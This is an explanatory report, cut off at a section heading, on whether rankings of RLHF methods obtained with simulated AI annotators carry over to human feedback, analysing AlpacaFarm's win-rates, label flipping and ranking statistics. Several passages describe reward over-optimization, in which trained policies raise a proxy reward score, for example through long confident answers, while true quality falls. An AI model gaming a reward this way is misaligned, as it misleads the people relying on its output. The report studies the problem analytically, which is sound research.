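# Does randomizing simulated feedback make rankings of alignment methods transfer to real human feedback?

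## What does it mean for a ranking of training methods to transfer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. Several competing methods now use such judgements. To find out which works best, researchers have to train a model with each method and then ask people to compare the results, which is expensive and slow. Many therefore use other AI models in place of people.

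People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently if asked again. Some researchers make simulated annotators more realistic by adding similar variability. They draw each judgement at random from a set of differently prompted models, give the models invented personas, or reverse a fixed share of judgements at random. Whether the resulting ranking of methods holds with real people is an empirical question, and it is easily confused with similar-sounding ones.

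### How a model learns from preference pairs

Training starts from a language model that has learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example requests with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper that introduced a simulator for human feedback, describes the usual next step. Developers draw two responses to the same request from the SFT model and ask an annotator which is better. The two responses and the annotator's label make a preference pair.

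Most methods then fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to request $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

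The predicted chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The scores therefore reflect how much annotators disagree. If they pick one response 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1, and if they split evenly, it is 0.

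A method is a training procedure, and the policy is the model it produces. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. PPO caps how much a single update can increase the training objective by moving the policy further. Developers usually subtract a penalty, $\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$, from the reward to keep the policy near the SFT model.

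Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with that same log-ratio, so training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

Best-of-n draws n responses to each query and returns the one with the highest reward score, without changing the model's weights. Drawing the additional responses takes extra compute on every query. Expert iteration does this sampling during training instead. Developers run best-of-n on a new set of requests, then fine-tune the SFT model on the highest-scoring responses.

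All of these methods optimize an imperfect proxy for what people want. Over-optimization happens when training pushes the reward model's score so high that true quality, after rising for a while, starts to fall. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy earns more reward even on new requests, but higher reward no longer means higher quality. A typical symptom is long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones.

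This matters for comparisons because some methods optimize harder than others, and the same method optimizes harder with more training steps or a larger n. If the decline comes too late in a simulator, or never comes, the method that optimizes hardest will look better than it is.

### Why researchers simulate the annotators

Researchers simulate feedback mainly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3,000 to label responses to 10,000 training instructions, and another $242 each time they evaluated a model. A thousand labels from their simulated annotators cost $6. Simulated annotators are also fast, and a second laboratory can rerun the same prompts but would struggle to rehire the same crowdworkers.

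A simulated annotator can be a reward model instead of a prompted language model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces human feedback with a large "gold" reward model, a setup that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023 to study over-optimization without paying human annotators.

Simulated labels can differ from human ones through bias or variance. Variance is disagreement between repeated labels of the same pair, and bias is the error that remains after averaging many labels. An annotator that always picks the longer response has no variance, because it gives the same label every time, but averaging won't remove its error. An annotator that seven times in ten picks the response most people like has high variance but no bias, because a majority vote over many of its labels picks that response.

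Dubois and colleagues estimated bias and variance with majority votes. For variance, they counted how often one held-out label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. For bias, they counted how often the majority of four simulated labels differed from the majority of four human labels. This treats the human majority as correct even if it is mistaken, so human bias is zero by definition.

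Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but high in bias. Reversing AI labels at random makes them noisier, and drawing them from a mixed pool usually does too. It is much less clear that either step makes them less biased, and much of the argument over randomized feedback depends on this difference between adding noise and reducing bias.

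Robotics has used the same idea for longer. In domain randomization, engineers randomly vary a simulator's properties, such as friction or lighting, so that a controller trained there also works in the real world. The aim is to narrow the sim-to-real gap, the difference between results in simulation and in the real setting.

### Three claims about people

A good result in simulation can support three claims about people. Policy transfer is the claim that a policy trained on simulated labels will do well with real users. Score prediction is the claim that a simulated judge's score for a finished policy matches the score people would give it. Ranking transfer is the claim that training methods rank in the same order whether their policies are trained on simulated labels and judged in simulation, or trained on human labels and judged by people. The usual score in this literature is the win-rate,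 the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's response to that of a fixed reference model.

Researchers need rankings to transfer if they plan to choose a method cheaply in simulation and then spend their budget for human feedback on the method that ranked first. This report is about ranking transfer, and evidence for the other two claims bears on it only indirectly.

AlpacaFarm shows that a method's rank can transfer to human feedback even when the policy trained in simulation does not. When people judged, PPO trained on the simulator's randomized labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% won by the SFT model it started from. Yet PPO retrained on human labels won 55% and led the methods trained on both simulated and human labels, just as it had in simulation. A PPO policy trained on a single consistent GPT-4 annotator, with no added randomness, won 50%.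 Dubois and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which a simulator that imitates human noise yields worse policies. They accept it because they want the simulator to rank methods, not to produce policies.

Preserving a ranking is easier than predicting scores. If every simulated win rate were eight points below the human one, the scores would be wrong but the order would be the same. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) set the same limited goal for robots in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They want the better of two real policies to also score better in the simulator, even if the simulator doesn't reproduce each success rate. However, their policies learned from real data, and the simulator only evaluates them. Ranking transfer in the full sense also involves training the policies on simulated labels. Errors can then enter during training, judging or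 both, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a benchmark score as a measurement that, under the usual sampling conditions, supports an estimate of performance on new examples of the same kind. Any broader inference needs extra assumptions, which researchers should state and then test. For a ranking to transfer, it would be enough to assume that the simulator's errors affect every method under comparison to about the same degree. A simulated annotator with a mild preference for long answers meets this assumption if all the methods lengthen answers equally, but not if one lengthens them far more than the rest.

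Whether a ranking transfers can also depend on whether "method" means an algorithm or one configuration of it. Dubois and colleagues chose a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. PPO may keep its rank when tuned separately for each kind of label, even if a particular configuration does not.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Suppose researchers use four methods to train policies on human labels, then do the same with labels from simulator A and with labels from simulator B. People judge the policies trained on human labels, and each simulator judges the policies trained on its own labels. The win-rates below are invented.

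| Method | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Best-of-n | 55% | 52% | 45% |
| DPO | 45% | 43% | 47% |
| Expert iteration | 40% | 39% | 40% |

Each simulator ranks one neighbouring pair of methods in the wrong order. Simulator A swaps PPO and best-of-n, which are one point apart under human feedback. Simulator B swaps best-of-n and DPO, which are ten points apart, so its mistake is worse.

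Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from -1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The human win-rates average 49 and deviate from that by 7, 6, -4 and -9. Simulator A's average 46, with deviations of 4, 6, -3 and -7. The products of the paired deviations sum to 139, and the squared deviations sum to 182 for the humans and 110 for simulator A, so the correlation is $r = 139/\sqrt{182 \times 110} \approx 0.98$. The same steps for simulator B give $86/\sqrt{182 \times 74} \approx 0.74$.

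Spearman correlation ignores the scores and compares ranks, from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. With $n$ methods, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of method $i$,

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Two methods are one place off in each simulator's ranking, so both simulators score $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, even though one swap is harmless and the other is serious.

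Li and colleagues proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to repair this. Let $R_i$ be the real performance of candidate $i$ and $R_{S,i}$ its simulated performance, for $N$ candidates:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(R_{S,i} < R_{S,j}) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the simulator puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each candidate contributes its worst misordering, measured by the gap in real performance, and the MMRV is the average of these contributions. In simulator A, PPO and best-of-n contribute 0.01 each and the other two contribute 0, which gives 0.02/4 = 0.005. In simulator B, best-of-n and DPO contribute 0.10 each, which gives 0.20/4 = 0.05. Lower is better, and 0 means no misordering. Robotics papers now often report the MMRV alongside a correlation, as *Evaluating Gemini Robotics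 Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) does for eight variants of one policy.

Pearson correlation also distinguished A from B, but Li and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on it alone. It gives a lower score to a simulator that gets every comparison right if the simulated and human results follow a curve instead of a line. And when all the candidates perform about equally well, small differences that may be noise can change it a lot. Noise on that scale is normal. The win-rates in AlpacaFarm, each from 805 instructions, had an uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way, so a one-point gap like the one between PPO and best-of-n in the table would mean very little.

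Four methods are also very few for a rank correlation. *H2RBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark with four methods per task, pools 16 method-task pairs before computing its correlations, on the grounds that rank statistics within a single task are unstable. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders have a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher with the true order, so a simulator that ranked the methods at random would do as well as A and B one time in six.

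Researchers usually want to pick the best method, and none of the three statistics directly measures whether a simulator lets them do so. Simulator A has the lower MMRV, yet it ranks best-of-n first, which scores one point below the best method with people. Simulator B ranks PPO first, which is the right choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) derives the largest loss possible for a reported MMRV, where the loss is the gap in human score between the best method and the one chosen. With $K$ candidates, a single score for each, one clear top scorer in simulation and an MMRV of $v$, the loss cannot exceed $Kv/2$. This limit is one point for A, which equals its actual loss, and ten points for B, whose actual loss is zero. Scores that average over several tasks need more care. Viola constructs an evaluator that orders three policies correctly on each of three tasks, for an MMRV of 0,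 but still gives the worst policy the highest average.

A Spearman correlation of 0.8 over four methods puts no limit on the loss, because the two swapped methods could differ by any amount. Viola calculates that the same is true of the 0.98 correlation between AlpacaEval, an automatic judge of chat models, and a human-voted leaderboard of 38 models. Both results assume the worst possible pattern of errors, and ordinary errors cause much smaller losses. When Viola added random errors of various sizes to nine published tables of results, the limit implied by the Pearson correlation was 31 to 180 times the average loss that occurred, and the limit implied by the MMRV was about five or six times that average.

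## How well did AlpacaFarm's rankings match those from human feedback?

AlpacaFarm is the most direct published test of ranking transfer for language models. In 2023 Dubois and colleagues ran several methods twice, once with simulated labels and once with crowdworkers' labels. Simulated annotators then judged the policies trained on simulated labels, and crowdworkers judged those trained on crowdworkers' labels. The team reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two resulting rankings. The figure is correct, but only four of the methods learned from preference labels, and most of the systems ranked did not. The experiment also offers direct evidence on whether randomness in the labels improves a ranking, but from only one pair of methods.

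Every method started from LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The model is very weak by 2026 standards, so the win-rates are of historical interest. AlpacaFarm's design still matters because later researchers have copied parts of it, including the rate at which it randomly flips labels.

### Simulated and human labels

The instructions came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 requests with answers from OpenAI's Davinci003 model. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of them to produce the SFT model and used another 10,000 to collect preferences. The SFT model wrote pairs of responses to these, and both crowdworkers and simulated annotators labelled the pairs. They used another 20,000 unlabelled instructions for methods such as PPO, which generate new responses during training.

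The team developed the pool's 13 annotators at different stages of the project. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. Their prompts differed in the number of worked examples, the number of pairs to label at once and the format of the answer. One GPT-4 prompt explicitly asked the model to prefer long responses, and another asked it to prefer short ones. All 13 annotators sampled at a temperature of 1, so the same model could answer the same question differently. The team also shuffled the order of the two responses, because the models tended to pick whichever came first. Most of the variation in the pool came from the underlying model, and annotators that ran on the same model agreed with one another more than with the rest.

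The pool imitates disagreement between people. To imitate the inconsistency of a single person, the team also flipped each training label with a probability of 25%. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which match the original label half the time. This halved the cost, since only the other labels required a model. The team left out the flips when the pool judged finished policies, because flips at a uniform rate pull every win-rate towards 50% without changing the order.

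The human labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The team gave 34 crowdworkers a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the team's own answers more than 70% of the time. The guidelines asked them to consider helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, along with their own taste. The team later dropped one worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. That worker may well have been clicking at random, but removing people for disagreeing with GPT-4 makes the remaining human labels slightly more likely to agree with a simulator built partly on GPT-4. The final human feedback came from 13 people.

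### Win-rates in simulation and with people

Both kinds of judge compared each policy's responses with Davinci003's on the same 805 instructions. Besides PPO, DPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, Dubois and colleagues tried three simpler or less common methods:

- Binary FeedME fine-tunes the SFT model on the preferred response from each pair.
- Binary reward conditioning fine-tunes on both responses, with a marker in front of each that shows whether it won, and then prompts the policy with the winning marker.
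- Quark sorts the policy's own responses by reward score and trains repeatedly on the top group.

The table gives the win-rates in per cent. Most have an uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way.

| System | Learned from preference labels? | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not in this experiment | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | Not in this experiment | 61.4 | 52.9 |
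| PPO | Yes | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | Yes | 46.8 | no result |
| Best-of-1024 | Yes | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | Yes | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | No | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | No | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | Yes | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | Yes | 35.6 | no result |
| Binary reward conditioning | Yes | 32.4 | no result |
| Davinci001 | Not in this experiment | 24.4 | 32.5 |
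| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | No | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The main practical conclusion carries over from simulated to human feedback, since PPO ranked first among the methods tested in both settings. PPO improved on its starting point, the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples, by 10.1 points with simulated feedback and 10.8 with human feedback. Best-of-1024 improved on the same SFT model by 8.3 and 6.4 points, respectively.

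Agreement is worse lower in the ranking. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points over the SFT model in simulation but 1.4 with human feedback, which is within the uncertainty. Binary FeedME tied with the SFT model in simulation but scored 6.4 points below it with human feedback. A developer who relied on the simulation would have chosen the right method but expected a clear improvement from expert iteration.

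The simulation was also wrong about whether any of these policies could beat Davinci003. None won half of its comparisons in simulation, but when people judged the outputs, PPO clearly won more than half and best-of-1024 won about half.

### What the correlation of 0.98 rests on

The paper's abstract mentions eleven models, but only ten systems in the table have both a simulated and a human win-rate. Two neighbouring pairs change places between the columns: ChatGPT with PPO, and the two SFT models with each other. Four systems are therefore one rank off, and the formula for the Spearman correlation gives

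$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.98$$

Four of the ten systems, GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and LLaMA 7B, were not trained by the team. Each is the same model in both columns, and only the judge changes. They are also easy to rank. GPT-4 wins most of its comparisons and untuned LLaMA loses nearly all of its own, so almost any sensible judge would put them at the top and bottom, which raises the correlation. Without these four, the rankings of the remaining six systems differ by one swap, and the correlation is $1 - 12/210 \approx 0.94$. Dubois and colleagues also report this figure.

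Two of the remaining six are the SFT models, which learn from example answers and not from preferences, so they too are identical in both columns. They swapped ranks because the judges disagreed. The crowdworkers favoured the model trained on 10,000 examples by 3.6 points, and the simulated pool favoured the one trained on 52,000 by 2.5.

Only PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME went through the full test, in which both the labels and the judges changed from simulated to human. They ranked in that order with both kinds of feedback. This is a success for the simulator, but four methods would match in order by chance one time in 24. PPO's lead over best-of-1024 in simulation was also only 1.8 points, about as much as the uncertainty in either win-rate.

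A much cruder annotator, one that simply preferred longer answers, could have produced the same order. With human labels, PPO's answers averaged 683 characters after 40 training steps. Best-of-16, which did as well with people as best-of-1024, averaged 565 characters, expert iteration on best-of-16 samples averaged 458, and binary FeedME averaged 371. Both sets of judges ranked the four methods in this same order.

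The crowdworkers picked the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, and both also favoured responses with lists. Both rewarded more than length, since untuned LLaMA wrote the longest answers of any system and came last, but their shared preference for long answers might be enough to explain why they agreed on these four methods. To test whether the simulator matches human judgment beyond that preference, researchers would need a set of methods in which the better ones write shorter answers.

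The three methods without a human result leave a more serious gap. The team did not test Quark and binary reward conditioning with people because both had done badly during development. That was a reasonable way to save money, and most researchers would use a simulator the same way. But it means the experiment had little chance of catching a method that fails in simulation and succeeds with people. Such a mistake would be serious in practice because a developer who uses the simulator as a filter never discovers it. If the team had tested all six methods in their original set and found the same order, luck would have been a far weaker explanation, since a random order would have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching.

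DPO is missing from the human comparison because the team added it after the conference version of the paper, with only a simulated win-rate. It tied with PPO at 46.8%, so the simulator could not separate two of the most widely used methods, and no human evaluation compared them.

PPO needed a penalty ten times stronger with human labels than with simulated ones, so the test supports choosing PPO but not copying the settings that worked best in simulation.

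ChatGPT led PPO by 14.6 points in simulation but trailed it by 2.2 with crowdworkers, a large difference, though Dubois and colleagues regard the swap in rank as minor. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, which probably hurt it with judges who liked long answers. The limit can't explain why the simulated annotators rated ChatGPT so much higher than the crowdworkers did, since both groups judged the same answers. The reason may be a bias the team found in the simulated annotators, which favoured text from the model they ran on. Nine of the 13 ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and the simulated annotators as a group rated those two systems 8 to 9 points higher than the crowdworkers did. This bias should matter less among methods that all start from the same LLaMA model, but it makes the simulator less suitable for comparing models from different developers.

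The 805 test instructions were short and involved no follow-up questions. To check that they resembled real use, Dubois and colleagues picked 200 of the roughly 300,000 queries that a public demo of Alpaca had collected in a week. They found that the simulated pool ranked the systems similarly on both sets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Since the same pool judged both sets, this supports the choice of instructions but not the choice of judge.

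### What the randomness added

As a control without added randomness, Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, which makes the model's answers nearly deterministic. Its labels matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, the same rate as the randomized pool of prompts. A fourth crowdworker agreed with the majority 66% of the time, and the best single prompt in the pool did so 68% of the time.

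The sources of labels differed much more in variance, a measure on which labels chosen by coin toss would score 0.5. They also differed in whether training on their labels led to over-optimization.

| Source of labels | Variance | Over-optimization? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 without flips | 0.26 | No |
| Single GPT-4 prompt with flips | not reported | Yes, but weaker than for the pool with flips |
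| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

With human labels, win-rates rose and then fell as PPO trained for longer or as best-of-n and expert iteration used more samples. The pool of simulated annotators with random label flips reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win-rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 finished far ahead of PPO. With human labels, best-of-1024 finished 4.4 points behind PPO, so a researcher who relied on the single prompt would have chosen the wrong method.

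The mistake arose because the consistent annotator, a single GPT-4 prompt, overstated the benefit of heavy sampling. With human labels and judges, best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons and best-of-1024 won 50.7%, so 64 times as many samples brought no improvement. With the GPT-4 prompt, the extra samples kept raising the win-rate. The simulator's error therefore concerned how many samples to draw as much as which method was best.

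This one pair is the strongest evidence from AlpacaFarm that randomness can correct a ranking, but it is still fairly weak. AlpacaFarm ran only PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration with the single GPT-4 prompt, so there is no full ranking to compare with the one from the randomized pool. That same prompt also both supplied the labels and judged the policies, so the two simulators differ in the preferences being learned and the standard of judgement as well as in variance.

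To find out which kind of randomness mattered, AlpacaFarm ran best-of-n with and without each one. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt produced over-optimization, and adding them to the pool produced the strongest over-optimization. The pool alone did not produce it, even though its 13 annotators disagreed with one another far more often than GPT-4 disagreed with itself. This suggests that a varied panel of annotators may not be enough to make a simulator behave realistically. However, the test covered only best-of-n, so it doesn't show whether the pool alone would have put PPO ahead of best-of-1024.

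Dubois and colleagues suggest that variability causes over-optimization by degrading the reward model. At a flip rate of 25%, half of the labels are effectively random and carry no information about quality, so the reward model makes more mistakes and gives some poor responses high scores. Best-of-n rarely encounters one of these responses when it draws only a few samples per request, but it often does when it draws a thousand, and it then returns that response because the score is too high.

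The flips did not make the simulated annotators more accurate. The pool's estimated bias was 0.38 without flips and 0.35 with them, but random flips cannot correct an annotator's errors, so the small drop is probably noise in the estimate. One of the best GPT-4 prompts had an estimated bias of 0.33, so on this measure a single good prompt was at least as close to people as the randomized pool.

The team tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimization, rather than deriving it from human behaviour. The resulting variance is about as far above the human figure as the variance of the pool without flips is below it.

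A rough calculation shows what rate would have matched people. Suppose that every pair is equally contested, so that each label picks the more popular response with the same probability $p$. A majority of three labels then picks it with probability $M = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, and a fourth label disagrees with that majority with probability

$$V = p(1-M) + (1-p)M$$

The pool's variance of 0.26 corresponds to $p \approx 0.80$. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers $p$ to $0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65$, which gives $V \approx 0.43$, as the team measured. The human variance of 0.35 corresponds to $p \approx 0.73$, which the pool reaches when only about 11% of labels are flipped. At a flip rate of 17.5%, the variance is about 0.39, above the human level, yet the team saw no over-optimization.

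If the team varied the flip rate on the full pool, over-optimization appeared only when simulated labels were noisier than human ones. Something besides random error would then have to contribute to over-optimization with human labels. For example, people might have consistent preferences that a reward model learns badly. In that case, the flips produce over-optimization without reproducing what causes it in human feedback, so there is less reason to expect them to work for methods the team did not test.

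The 25% noise rate has nevertheless become something of a convention. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains its reward models on AlpacaFarm data with 25% label noise. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) does the same, on the grounds that this models real-world data more closely. Both papers test remedies for over-optimization at a noise level that Dubois and colleagues picked because it causes over-optimization. This is a sensible way to create the problem in experiments, but it gives weaker evidence about how much a remedy would help with human labels, or which remedy would help most.

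### How people judged the policies trained in simulation

For PPO, there are also results where one kind of annotator judged a policy trained on the other kind's labels. Dubois and colleagues had crowdworkers judge PPO policies trained on simulated labels. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) later used the simulated judges to evaluate the PPO policy trained on human labels. The win-rates are again in per cent.

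| Policy | Judged by people | Judged by the simulated pool |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before any preference training | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| PPO trained on human labels | 55.1 | 48.5 |
| PPO trained on the pool's labels with flips | 43 | 46.8 |
| PPO trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels | 50 | no result |

Training on human labels raised PPO's win-rate by 11 or 12 points over the SFT model, whether people or the pool of simulated annotators judged the outputs. Training on the pool's labels raised it by 10 points when the pool judged, but not at all when people did.

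This helps explain how PPO's rank could transfer even though its policy did not. For PPO, the simulator's errors in labelling and in judging roughly cancelled, probably because the comparison mainly measures how well each method learns to satisfy the annotators it is trained with. PPO did this best with both simulated and human annotators. If so, the ranking should transfer as long as the methods differ mainly in how effectively they optimize. It is less likely to transfer when one method is unusually good at exploiting a quirk of the simulated annotators, because a judge with the same quirk will reward the exploit.

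Answer length may be one such quirk. When PPO was trained on the pool's labels, its answers grew from 638 characters after 20 training steps to 863 after 80. With human labels, they shrank from 683 characters after 40 steps to 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. The weaker penalty in simulation may explain some of this difference. The longer answers were not necessarily more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the policy trained in simulation produced a long history with invented founding tribes and a Roman conquest. The policy trained on human labels also made mistakes, such as calling Bismarck the city's mayor.

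Dubois and colleagues attribute the gap between 43% and 50% to a trade-off between imitating human noise and training good policies, and they recommend a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the crowdworkers' labels were also noisy, with a variance of 0.35 against 0.43 for the pool with flips, yet PPO trained on them won 55%. The pool's labels also differ from GPT-4's in their preferences, since eight of the 13 annotators ran on weaker models. Human evaluation of a PPO policy trained on the pool without flips would have separated the effect of noise from that of preferences, but the team did not report one.

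### Tests since 2023

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the AlpacaFarm experiment with newer models. That would mean training models with several methods, on simulated labels and on human labels, and having each kind of annotator judge the models trained on its own labels. One obvious reason is the cost of human feedback. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared an AI judge with people on a small sample of finished models, and the judge and the people agreed on which model was better in all six comparisons. Extending the human check to the study's five models and four methods would have taken about 20,000 judgements.

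Repeating AlpacaFarm would take a study of similar size. All the methods can share one set of 10,000 training labels, and each needs another 805 judgements, so ten methods would take about 18,000 labels. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label, they would cost at least $18,000. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but many academic groups use simulators because they cannot.

Xu and colleagues ran the closest partial repetition, using the same LLaMA 7B model and the same two sets of labels. They were testing their own method, the pairwise Cringe loss, which makes preferred responses more likely and individual words in rejected ones less likely. An older binary version treats each response as either good or bad. The simulated pool judged every policy in the table below, so only the source of the training labels changes between the columns.

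| Method | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Cringe, two rounds | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| Pairwise Cringe, one round | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| DPO | 50.2 | 46.8 |
| PPO | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Binary Cringe, one round | 45.9 | 45.6 |

The order is the same in both columns, apart from the tie between DPO and PPO. This extends the original result to methods that Dubois and colleagues had not considered, and suggests that replacing human training labels with simulated ones can leave a ranking unchanged if the judge stays the same. It doesn't show that people would agree with the judge, and they might not, since the pool's judges put the two versions of PPO 1.7 points apart and people put them 12 points apart. It is also unclear how DPO and PPO compare, because DPO's lead with human labels is about the size of the uncertainty in a single win-rate, and the simulated results for each method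 come from a single training run.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compared DPO with iterative label refinement (ILR), first using simulated feedback and then using human feedback with a much larger model. ILR uses annotators' comparisons to replace flawed examples in the fine-tuning data, then retrains the model on the improved data. In the simulations, a small language model wrote the example answers and compared responses, and a larger model learned from both. The small model's mistakes were mostly systematic, such as failures of reasoning, whereas AlpacaFarm's flips are purely random. ILR beat DPO in all four simulated settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following.

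The team then recruited people and gave them only one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. Over two rounds of training on this feedback, ILR again improved Llama 3 70B, a model ten times the size of AlpacaFarm's, more than DPO did. This matches the earlier ranking, but a ranking of two methods would match by chance half the time, and the results were judged by GPT-4o rather than by people.

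The simulation also underestimated the quality of human comparisons. Ye and colleagues found that the human results most resembled simulations with unreliable example answers and reliable comparisons. DPO brought little or no improvement when it used the small model's comparisons, but with human comparisons it improved the model at first and then levelled off. If the two methods had been closer in performance, an error of this kind might have changed their ranking.

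Another experiment shows that changing the simulator can by itself alter a ranking. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) first compared methods using a deterministic reward model as the annotator, then used GPT-4o-mini to introduce some of the randomness of human choices. The results of two methods that seek out informative comparisons, APL and XPO, reversed relative to a simpler baseline when the annotator changed. With GPT-4o-mini, APL learned quickly at first but finished behind the baseline, while XPO finished ahead of it. GPT-4o-mini differs from the reward model in its preferences as well as its randomness, so the reversal can't be attributed to randomness alone. The experiment also had no human labels to show which simulator was more accurate.

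If the ranking of methods depends on the model they start from, even a perfect simulation of human feedback on LLaMA 7B's outputs would reveal little about rankings for other models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports such a dependence for accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. At three billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning came first and SimPO, a relative of DPO, came last. At seven billion, the order reversed completely, with SimPO scoring 85.8% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%.

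A simulator could still pass AlpacaFarm's test at both sizes if the human ranking also reversed. But researchers would have to check this for each new kind of model, and the check becomes harder as models improve. Dubois and colleagues assumed that the simulated annotators run on a much stronger model than the one being trained. GPT-4 was much stronger than LLaMA 7B, but a laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger one to use as the annotator.

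## When does noise in the labels leave a ranking unchanged?

Dubois and colleagues flipped labels for training but not for judging the finished policies, where uniform flips would have made evaluation more expensive without changing the ranking. In training, the same flips can change which method ranks first, because a bad reward model harms some methods more than others. Even with unlimited labels, a ranking can also reverse if the simulated population has the wrong mix of tastes or if mistakes are more common on some questions or answers than on others.

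### Random flips in judging

Suppose a policy truly wins a share $w$ of its comparisons, and each label has a probability $e$ of being reversed. The observed win-rate counts the wins that survive and the losses that turn into wins:

$$w' = (1-e)w + e(1-w) = e + (1-2e)w$$

As long as the flip rate $e$ is below 0.5, a policy with a higher true win-rate $w$ also has a higher win-rate $w'$ under the noisy labels, so the ranking stays the same. The gap between any two policies is multiplied by $1-2e$. At a flip rate of 25%, for example, true win-rates of 55% and 50% become 52.5% and 50%. At a flip rate of 50% all policies tie, and above that the ranking reverses.

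Smaller gaps are harder to detect. If each of two policies gets 800 labels, the difference between their win-rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A true gap of 5 points is then two standard errors, and the policies come out in the wrong order about 2% of the time. Flipping 25% of the labels halves the gap to one standard error, and the wrong order appears about 16% of the time. Getting back to 2% takes 3,200 labels per policy. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies the number of labels needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 4 at a flip rate of 25% and 25 at 40%.

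### Random flips in training

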